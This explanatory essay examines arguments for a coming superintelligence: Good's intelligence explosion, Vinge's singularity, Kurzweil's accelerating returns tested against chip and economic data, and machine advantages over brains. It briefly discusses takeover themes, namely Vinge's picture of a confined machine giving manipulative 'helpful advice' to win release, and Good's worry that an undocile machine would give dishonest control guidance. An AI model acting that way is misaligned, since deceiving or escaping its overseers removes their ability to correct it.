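# Why transhumanists and AGI enthusiasts expect superintelligence to transform the world

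## What superintelligence means and how the argument runs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field. Mathematicians and engineers have speculated about such machines since the first electronic computers, and many people now expect that building one would change human life faster and more deeply than farming or industry did. Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), a two-part essay on the site Wait But Why, is a widely read popular statement of their case. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reports a marked rise in projects that openly pursue superintelligence, some at firms founded solely for that purpose and others at established companies such as Meta and Alibaba.

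### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Urban sorts AI into three grades. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, a spam filter or the software that sets airline ticket prices, works in a single area. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do any intellectual task about as well as a human can. To explain what that involves, he uses professor Linda Gottfredson's description of intelligence, which lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience. For superintelligence, he uses the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires a machine to be far ahead of humans in fields that include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills.

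Urban lets the top grade run from a computer slightly smarter than a person to one trillions of times smarter, but he offers no scale that would give "trillions of times" a meaning. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, define intelligence without reference to humans, as an agent's capacity to steer the world towards what it prefers, across many kinds of problem, relative to the resources it uses. If two agents achieve the same result, the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent.

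In 2015 Urban wrote that people had built only narrow AI. He listed telling a dog from a cat and understanding a paragraph in a six-year-old's picture book among the things computers could not yet do. Computers can now do both, and a single language model can also translate, write programs and work through university mathematics. Such models are no longer narrow, although people still dispute whether any of them is an AGI.

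Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and fixed mental capacity. AGI enthusiasts want AGI built for the benefits they expect from it. Many people are both, but the aims differ. Transhumanists want to change human beings, and they could in principle do that with drugs, genetics or brain implants, without any AGI. An AGI enthusiast may want a machine to provide cures and cheap energy, and still want to remain an ordinary human.

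In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described the technical side of this difference. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent themselves, large networks that become intelligent together with their users, interfaces that closely join a person to a computer, and biological improvement of the brain. He used the term "intelligence amplification" for work that raises people's abilities, and thought it was probably an easier route than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. The two groups' hopes also overlap. Urban expects a superintelligence to be able to reverse ageing and cure disease, which is much of what transhumanists want. Vinge, imagining a world full of benevolent machine gods, remarked that one of his wishes might be to become one.

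### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The central idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. His June 1959 lecture for IBM's research centre, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), discussed early attempts to build machines modelled on the brain. Good argued that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he thought, was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

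The better-known version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be better at it than the people who designed it, and could therefore design a machine better than itself. The next machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

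This short argument depends mostly on its definition. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at AI research, so at least one further improvement follows. The definition leaves open how large that improvement would be, how long it would take, and whether the next one would be larger or smaller. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) later turned the reasoning into a formal argument with explicit premises.

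Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often leave out this condition, as the documentary maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. On Good's account, the builders would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. This is an odd thing to rely on, because a machine that was not docile would have no reason to give honest instructions.

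Barrat also points to the paper's opening sentence, which quotations likewise tend to omit. It claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat takes Good to mean that people faced so many connected dangers, including the nuclear arms race and pollution, that only something smarter than they were could save them. The founding text of the subject therefore expressed both the hope and the fear, though Barrat reports that Good later changed his mind.

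The argument about an explosion takes up only a small part of the paper. Good gave about four pages to ultraintelligent machines and their value, and most of the remaining fifty or so to recall, meaning and groups of brain cells. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He was closer in expecting the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a fair description of the networks behind present-day AI.

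### The five steps

Popular introductions add two things to Good's reasoning, a claim about history at the front and a claim about power at the end. The whole case then has five steps:

1. Change has been speeding up. Each advance in knowledge and tools helps to produce the next, so the coming decades should bring more change than the past ones did.
2. Minds far better than ours are possible. The human brain is not the best thinker that nature allows.
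3. Machines able to do AI research will improve their successors, which will then do that research better. The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement.
4. This loop can outrun human adaptation. Improvements may come faster than people, firms and governments can respond to them.
5. Greater intelligence gives greater power over the world, enough to transform medicine, industry and war.

Urban goes through all five steps in roughly this order, and he calls the intelligence explosion "the ultimate example" of the historical law of acceleration. The later steps do not depend on the first, although his description makes them look like a continuation of it. Even if historians showed that invention had been slowing for a century, a machine better than people at AI research could still design a better machine, and the rest of the reasoning would still hold. The case for expecting such a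 machine soon would be weaker, because most forecasts of the date extend some past trend.

The argument depends more on the other steps. If minds far better than ours are impossible, machines may still do AI research, but their successors will level off near human ability. The loop then stops, which undermines step 4, and the greatly superior intellect that step 5 is about never exists. Part of the argument would still survive, because a mind of human quality might run much faster than a brain. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought that even it would be hard to contain. But he doubted that speed could replace quality, and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand dog years would ever arrive at a human insight.

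Step 3 can fail even if superhuman minds are possible. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that John von Neumann, one of the designers of the early computers, considered a related problem in the late 1940s. He concluded that automata that build other automata produce simpler and simpler machines if they start below a critical level of complexity, but that above this level the process can become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues suspect that a similar threshold applies to AI. They distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns, from strong self-improvement, in which it gets better at improving. They find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong kind. Without strong self-improvement, step 4 also fails, because there is no self-improvement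 loop to outpace anyone. Human researchers might still build a superintelligence, and it might still be powerful, but it would arrive at the pace of human research.

The loop could also work slowly, with each generation of AI designing a better one but each taking several years and a new set of factories. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, a reference page written by a community that discusses AI risk, distinguishes a "hard" from a "soft" takeoff only by speed. In both, AI improves itself until it reaches some limit far above human ability. Under a soft takeoff, step 5 remains true as a general claim, but not in its most dramatic form, in which one machine or its owner gains overwhelming power before anyone can react. Urban illustrates the hard version with an AI that reaches the level of a four-year-old, produces a unified theory of physics within the hour, and ninety minutes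 later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. He presents this as a possibility and doesn't derive any of the figures.

The transformation of the world ultimately depends on step 5. If that step is false, the loop could run to its limit inside data centres, producing better proofs and programs, while hospitals and harvests went on changing at their usual rate. Urban defends the step with a single case, arguing that humans dominate the other animals, so "with intelligence comes power". But by his own account, people got so far ahead largely through language, writing and printing, which pooled the knowledge of many brains, so their success is weaker evidence for what one very clever mind could do. Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence as the capacity to bring about preferred outcomes efficiently, so more of it means more power almost by definition. But that definition moves the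 doubt to step 3, because AI research may produce only higher scores on intellectual tasks rather than more intelligence in this demanding sense.

Amadori and colleagues sort present-day expert opinion into three doctrines, which differ over parts of this argument. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that nobody will keep control of it, and that humanity will probably die out or permanently lose power. Both camps largely accept steps 2 to 5 but disagree about whether the machine will meet Good's condition of being docile. Holders of the replacement doctrine dispute steps 4 and 5. They expect AI to take over much human work, and some expect it to take over nearly all, but they foresee slower progress and no capability radical enough to overturn the existing economic and political order.

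### Three meanings of "singularity"

Many writers on this subject call the expected event "the singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. Futurists use the word more loosely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, complained in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that they were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

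The school of accelerating change, whose chief advocate is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, corresponds to step 1. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress also follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to date the arrival of AI fairly precisely.

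Yudkowsky called the second school the event horizon and credited it to Vinge. On this view, human brains have produced all technological and social progress so far, and once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong form of the view is that nobody can predict anything about life after that point.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school, which covers steps 3 and 4. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce better intelligence, the result is a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compared the strong claim to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then grow until it reached a physical limit, whereas with an average below one, a burst of progress would die out.

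The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. According to Yudkowsky, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099 contradicts two of the strong claims. One is the strong event horizon, under which no such prediction is possible. The other is the strong intelligence explosion, under which progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve. A popular account that combines Kurzweil's dates, Vinge's unpredictability and Good's intelligence explosion is therefore less coherent than it sounds.

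Later authors have mostly settled on Good's meaning. Chalmers uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, in which machines create more intelligent machines, whether or not the process also keeps speeding up or diverges to infinity. Zhang and colleagues call the supposed end state the singularity, the process that leads to it the intelligence explosion, and the mechanism recursive self-improvement.

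### Why Vinge thought prediction would fail

Vinge noted that von Neumann had used the word "singularity" before him. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported von Neumann's remark that technology appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event. He explained why with a comparison from evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each solution has to be tried out on living bodies. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Our models of the future would then stop applying, because they all describe a world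 in which human minds do the inventing.

Vinge had some evidence from his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology will make possible. He reported that more and more of them felt an opaque wall across the future, which had once seemed millions of years away and now seemed quite near.

Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of the thesis with chess. To know where IBM's computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But even a weak player can predict that he will lose, because he knows the computer is trying to win. Similarly, we can know where a superior mind will end up without knowing its methods, provided we know its goals, which were the subject of Good's condition. Vinge himself did not treat the future as totally unpredictable, since he discussed human extinction, lives without a natural end, and minds that copy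 and merge parts of themselves.

Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. He wrote that Good had caught the essence of the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences, and that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail, and compared the machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely find "helpful advice" for the captors that happened to lead to release. He argued that strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, which competition would favour. He expected legal bans to fail for the same reason, since each advance in automation brings an advantage that somebody else will take. This last argument is based on human rivalry and does not assume anything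 about what a superintelligence would want.

Vinge based his estimate of the date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the machines of 1992 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway.

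## The claim that technological change is speeding up

The first of the five steps is a claim about history, and Urban opened his January 2015 essay, which Gizmodo republished, with a thought experiment to support it. A time traveller fetches a man from 1750 and shows him cars, live sport from a thousand miles away, recorded music and a smartphone. Urban suggests that the man might die of shock. If the man then wanted to shock someone else as severely by bringing them to 1750, a visitor from 1500 would have to revise his map of the world but wouldn't die of shock at daily life. The man would need someone from about 12,000 BC, before farming, who had never seen a city or an ocean-going ship. The hunter-gatherer, in turn, would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language.

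Urban calls the gap a "Die Progress Unit". It shrinks from over 100,000 years to about 12,000, and then to a couple of hundred. He thinks the next one might take only a couple of decades, which would make the world of 2030 as shocking to us as 2015 was to the man from 1750. In a later talk, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he used George Washington as the traveller and Leonardo da Vinci as the visitor who survives.

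The example shows a real difference between the last few centuries and the millennia before them. But it measures change by how strange a place would look to a newcomer, and Urban imagined the newcomer's reactions. His claim that the same pattern holds in recent decades, with the world changing more between 1985 and 2015 than between 1955 and 1985, is weaker. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) answered that this may be true of information technology but false of most other fields, such as energy and transport. Airline passengers, for instance, moved from propeller aircraft to jets between 1955 and 1985, but flew no faster in 2015 than in 1985. Muehlhauser names Cowen, Thiel, Gordon and Huebner among those who argue that innovation in general has slowed, and Alexander, Smart and Gilder among the critics of their arguments.

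### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Urban takes his explanation from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which describes two feedback loops. First, people use the products of one stage of technology to make the next, as when engineers design a chip with software that runs on earlier chips. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which speeds up its development further.

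Kurzweil turns this into a small model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W then grows at a rate proportional to its own size, dW/dt = kW, which gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, as e^(gt), the equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W. The growth rate now rises exponentially and the doubling time keeps shrinking, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The general formula he prints as the solution grows more slowly, with only t squared in the exponent, but his equations do have a double exponential solution.

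The model depends on k staying constant, so that a given amount of computing yields the same amount of new knowledge however much engineers already know. If research gets harder as people use up the easier discoveries, k falls and growth may not accelerate at all. Even if k stays constant, Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that double exponential growth eventually outruns every ordinary exponential but has no mathematical singularity, meaning a definite date at which it becomes infinite. Kurzweil accepts this and uses "singularity" to mean a phase of growth so steep that it looks vertical to people with unenhanced brains.

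Kurzweil describes the progress of any single method as an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises rapidly and levels off as the method matures. He holds that engineers then move to a new method whose own curve is just beginning, so that progress across successive methods remains exponential. His strongest example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and counted five successive methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his account, the time this measure took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

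Four successful changes of method are decent evidence that a fifth is possible, but they can't show that someone will always find the next one in time. Kurzweil nevertheless treats the trend as a law, and according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his ideas, he thinks it makes the singularity inevitable. He has said that by 2029 AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold.

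Urban gives three reasons why such forecasts sound absurd to most of us. First, we extend history in a straight line, and even those who start from today's rate of change forget that the rate is rising. Second, the recent past is a poor guide, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight and we may be on a flat part of an S-curve. Third, our own experience limits what we can imagine. Few people could have imagined in advance that Kurzweil's phone would be a thousand times more powerful than the computer he had used at MIT forty years earlier, at about a millionth of the size and price.

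This argument has some merit. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls biochemists in 1990 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and wrongly doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. But he also describes investors who made the opposite mistake. Those who invested in railways in the 1830s and internet companies in the late 1990s were right that these industries were growing, but expected far too much too soon. Urban's three reasons explain why people might reject a true forecast, but they would also lead people to reject many false ones.

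Kurzweil adds that technology is now reaching the "knee" of the exponential curve, after which growth becomes explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, because it has the same shape everywhere, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

### What $1,000 of computing buys

The law of accelerating returns can be checked most directly in computing, because Kurzweil and Urban attached numbers and dates to it. Both start from an estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Urban reports a second method of Kurzweil's, which scales up an expert's estimate for one part of the brain by weight and gives about 10¹⁶. Vinge worries that single neurons may do far more computing than most researchers suppose, which would make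 both figures too low. Kurzweil replies that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years. If computing power doubles every year, each factor of ten adds a little over three years.

Urban wrote that in 2015, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ calculations per second, a thousandth of what a human brain performs. He expected it to buy the equivalent of a whole brain by 2025. For that to happen, the computing power $1,000 buys would have to double about every year. But he supports the forecast with Moore's law, which he states as a doubling about every two years. At that rate, $1,000 would buy only about 32 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2015, and wouldn't buy the equivalent of a brain until around 2035.

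The faster pace, roughly a doubling every year, comes from Kurzweil. The double exponential formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines implies that computing power would grow roughly 1,500-fold between 2015 and 2025. Urban puts computers at a trillionth of a brain's computing power in 1985, a billionth in 1995 and a millionth in 2005, which also works out to a doubling every year.

A graphics card gives a fair idea of what the money eventually bought. PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080* lists that card at $999, released on 30 January 2025. Its speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact but lets the chip process more numbers per second. The table compares NVIDIA's published peak rates for the card with Urban's two figures.

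| Precision | Operations per second | Gain over 10¹³ | Further gain needed to reach 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 6-fold | 178-fold |
| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 23-fold | 44-fold |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 45-fold | 22-fold |
| 4-bit | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 90-fold | 11-fold |

The forecast failed at every numerical precision. NVIDIA also quotes double the 4-bit rate for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros, but even that is less than a fifth of the forecast speed. All these rates are theoretical peaks, and the buyer also needs a computer to put the card in.

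There is a good case for using the lower rows. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks 32-bit speed, but notes that AI developers usually train at lower precision and may get more out of the same chip. Signals between neurons are also noisy, so a comparison with the brain hardly needs 32 bits. But engineers cannot repeat the gain from moving from 32 bits to 4, since only two more halvings would reach a single bit. Urban also doesn't give the precision behind his 2015 figure. If it was 32-bit, part of the 90-fold gain in the bottom row comes from counting lower-precision operations.

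The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. On that measure, the 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit rates in the table are equal. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year. Progress was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

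At 49% a year, performance per dollar would grow about 54-fold in ten years. Two NVIDIA chips show the same pace. The GB300, on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. An older Epoch AI analysis found slower growth, with a doubling every 2.07 years for the graphics chips machine-learning researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the top chips of each period. These series cover different hardware from Kurzweil's, but none shows the sustained yearly doubling his curve requires. If the RTX 5080's successors improve at Epoch AI's latest rate, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ operations per second around 2031 at 4 bits and around 2038 at 32 bits.

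A late date for parity does not mean that AGI will be equally late. Muehlhauser points out that an AGI need not work like a brain, just as a plane does not work like a bird, and might need much less computing power. Plentiful computing mainly allows less efficient designs to succeed. Kurzweil and Urban both wrote that hardware alone would not make a machine intelligent. Costs also depend on more than chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that, for frontier models, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen each year to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level. That is far faster than chips have improved, and faster than even a yearly doubling would explain. Over these few years, the price of AI performance has therefore fallen faster than Kurzweil's curve would suggest, although hardware has improved more slowly than he predicted.

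### A century of progress by 2014

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also puts dates on his claims about technology as a whole, assuming that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He estimates that the twentieth century achieved about as much as twenty years would at the rate of 2000. The world would make that much progress again in the fourteen years to 2014, and again in the seven years to 2021. Over the twenty-first century, it would make about a thousand times as much progress as in the twentieth.

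These figures mostly follow from the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. At that pace, the first twenty years' worth of progress takes about twelve and a half years and the second about six and a half, close to what Kurzweil says. His starting figure is less firm, since he put the twentieth century at 25 years of progress in his 2001 essay and at 20 by 2005.

Nobody can test the claims for 2014 and 2021 as stated, because they have no unit of progress. A test would need a list of the twentieth century's achievements and an agreed way to weigh antibiotics against smartphones. Urban's time traveller offers a rough substitute. If Kurzweil is right, a visitor from 2000 should have found 2014 about as astonishing as a visitor from 1900 would have found 2000. By this standard the claim for 2014 looks plainly wrong, because the visitor from 2000 would have met smartphones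 and social networks in a world of familiar houses, cars, aircraft and hospitals, while the visitor from 1900 would never have seen an aeroplane, a television, a computer or an antibiotic.

Urban calls the years from 2008 to 2015 less groundbreaking, at least in technology, although most of them fall within Kurzweil's first period. He explains the lull as the flat part of an S-curve and suggests a new spurt may be coming. He may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if fast change confirms it and slow change is treated as a pause.

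Kurzweil's more specific predictions are easier to check. Urban credits him with a good record, and an article Urban links to gives a success rate of 86%. Muehlhauser traces that number to Kurzweil's own 2010 assessment and says that independent graders give him a much lower score. Muehlhauser guesses that the record is still fairly impressive, but says nobody can compare it with other futurists' records because no one else has written down so many specific forecasts over several decades.

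### Whether the milestones were selected

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic, and the points fall near a straight line. The gap between events shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web.

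Kurzweil chose the events on his chart himself, which could have produced the trend. To argue that the trend does not depend on his choice, he presents a second chart that combines fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. It shows the same trend with more scatter.

This addresses the suspicion that he chose events to suit his theory, but all the compilers may share a bias. People know recent history in more detail, so they list the personal computer and the Web as separate milestones and treat a hundred thousand years of stone tools as one. Anyone who leaves gaps between events roughly in proportion to how long ago they happened will get a straight line on this kind of chart. A scholar in 1750 could have drawn one too, with the printing press and the experimental method close together at the end.

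The horizontal scale adds to the difficulty because it counts years before the present. If the gap between each event and the next is proportional to how long ago the event happened, the gaps shrink to nothing at the present, whatever year that is. The lists may still reflect some real acceleration, but readers cannot use the chart to distinguish it from the effect of the compilers' point of view.

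### Population and output over the very long run

Economic history offers better evidence, because it starts from quantities that someone could in principle have counted. The best-known study is by the economist Michael Kremer, published in 1993. According to Ord's summary, Kremer found that population and economic growth rates had risen substantially over the last million years, with growth roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. The usual explanation is that more people have more useful ideas, and everybody can use each one. For most of history, better techniques mainly meant that the land could feed more people.

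If the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population P, then dP/dt = kP². Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, but under this equation each takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many fit into 2,000 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it has a singularity in their sense. Ord thinks nobody in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. The equation may describe a long stretch of history well and then stop applying.

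Kremer's relation stopped applying. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year and has since fallen by more than half. As people became richer they had fewer children, so new ideas no longer led to faster population growth, and with it more people to come up with ideas. World output also grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than it has since. This is the historical evidence that fits Urban's forecast least well, because growth stopped accelerating in the same decades whose trend he wants to extend. Some economists expect AI to restart the process, since people could add AI workers much faster than they can raise children.

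Robin Hanson, another economist, reads the same history as a series of steps. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted world output with three modes of growth, each with its own fixed rate. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and about every 909 years under farming, and he estimates a doubling time of 6.3 years under industry. That last figure is the limit his fitted curve approaches, whereas at the recent growth rate of roughly 3% a year, world output takes more than twenty years to double. Since each mode grew around a hundred times faster than the one before, Hanson suggested that another might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. He called this only a weak suggestion, and it rests on just two past transitions.

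Both readings depend on very poor data. Estimates of world population in 10,000 BC range from about one million to ten million, and economists mostly infer prehistoric output from population and an assumed subsistence income, so the output figures are not independent of the population figures. These errors are too small to change the broad contrast between early and modern growth. A tenfold error in the starting population changes the average growth rate over the next 10,000 years by only about 0.02 percentage points a year, compared with modern growth of around 3%.

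The data are too rough to show whether growth rose smoothly, as in Kremer's equation, or in a few jumps, as Hanson proposes. If the rise was smooth, the last sixty years are a clear break from it. If it came in jumps, steady growth between them is to be expected, and the past is very little help in predicting when the next one will come.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in present-day statistics. He uses "singularity" for a boundary beyond which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily producers can replace conventional inputs, such as labour, with information and computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, cheap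 computing takes over a growing share of production and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, the inputs that computers cannot replace become a bottleneck.

Hanson describes a typical run of the model in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias. The amount of labour stays constant, technical progress makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. An economy on this path would show signs of it long before growth became explosive, and Nordhaus looked for those signs in American data.

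Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports that productivity growth was not accelerating, that the prices of investment goods (computers and software as well as buildings and machinery) were not falling faster and faster relative to wages, and that the stock of capital was not rising rapidly relative to output. On the other side, capital's share of national income was rising modestly. Hanson reports that the data contradict four of six predictions, while Futurism counts two of seven indicators in favour. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and a journal published a later version of his paper in 2021.

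These results count against Urban's picture of general acceleration at the time he was writing, but they are weaker evidence about the future. The data predate today's language models, and Nordhaus meant economists to update his tests as new figures came in. The tests are also suited to detecting a gradual change, in which computing spreads through the economy and replaces other inputs. If AI systems began to improve one another inside a few companies, productivity and capital figures for the whole US economy could look normal until the results reached other industries.

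## Why human-level ability is not expected to be the limit

There is no historical example of a mind much better than a human one, so enthusiasts support the second of the five steps by comparing the design limits on brains and machines. The brain evolved under limits that engineers don't face, such as skull size and a power supply of about 20 watts. They argue that a machine that merely matched human reasoning would be free of these limits, so it would already be ahead of people in other ways and would have room to improve.

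### The advantages of a machine at human level

The half of Urban's essay that Gizmodo republished lists these advantages, starting with hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the microprocessors of 2015 ran at two billion cycles a second (2 GHz). Signals travel through the brain at about 120 metres a second, while computers can communicate at the speed of light. A computer can also grow to any size and have a larger working memory and more exact long-term storage than a brain.

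Fast signals make a very large machine practical. A nerve signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In that time light travels about 250 kilometres through optical fibre, so the parts of a machine spread over several cities could exchange signals as quickly as the parts of a brain do.

Urban adds that transistors are more accurate than neurons and easier to replace, and that computers don't get tired. A computer working all 168 hours of the week would do about four times as much as a person working 40 hours at the same speed. But accurate transistors do not guarantee accurate thinking, since language models run on nearly faultless chips and still make mistakes that few people would make.

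The remaining advantages come from AI being software. Engineers can change a program, test the result and undo the change, which nobody can do with a brain. Making such changes is harder with present AI systems than Urban's description suggests, because their abilities are spread over billions of learned numbers, and engineers usually improve them by further training rather than by editing particular parts.

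What an AI has learned is easier to copy than what a person has learned, because a trained model is a set of files. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn human has to learn from scratch, because nobody can copy knowledge into a brain. He makes this contrast in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a rebuttal of an AI researcher who thinks such an explosion is impossible. Urban imagines a worldwide network in which anything one computer learned would reach all the others at once. Present models only partly work like this. Copies share everything the model learned in training, but what one copy picks up during a conversation doesn't reach the others unless someone stores it for them or uses it to train the next version.

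Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that divides into parallel parts. It improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. Pablo and Leo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, *Quality superintelligence*, adds that a quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

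Faster components lead towards the speed form of superintelligence, and copying and shared learning lead towards the collective form. Editing and larger size could improve quality, but only if someone finds a better way of thinking to build. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) makes a similar distinction. It calls faster hardware the more mundane and reliable route, and says that improving the mechanisms of thought looks harder and may run into fundamental limits that nobody yet understands.

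### Clock rate and the speed of thought

2 GHz is ten million times 200 Hz, but that is not a ratio of thinking speeds. Urban, in the second half of his Wait But Why essay, describes the common picture of a machine that thinks like a human but a million times faster, and so gets through a decade of thought in five minutes. A million-fold speedup would have that effect, but the clock rates don't support the factor of a million.

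The brain makes up for slow parts by using an enormous number of them at once. Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the whole brain assumes only 200 per connection. A processor core that does one calculation per cycle at 2 GHz does 2 × 10⁹ per second. By these figures, the brain does ten million times as many calculations per second as the core, even though each connection is ten million times slower than the core. AI chips catch up by also working in parallel, doing hundreds of thousands of calculations in each cycle.

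Output speed is a more useful comparison. Language models write in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A large commercial model commonly writes 50 tokens a second, or about 2,250 words a minute. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute and type at perhaps 40, so the model is about 15 times as fast as a speaker and over 50 times as fast as a typist.

These ratios do not measure thinking exactly either, because people can think without speaking and many models write long private reasoning before they answer. A model that writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer delivers the answer at only one and a half times talking speed. The model's lead is larger in reading, because it can process many tokens of a document in parallel and finish a book in about a minute.

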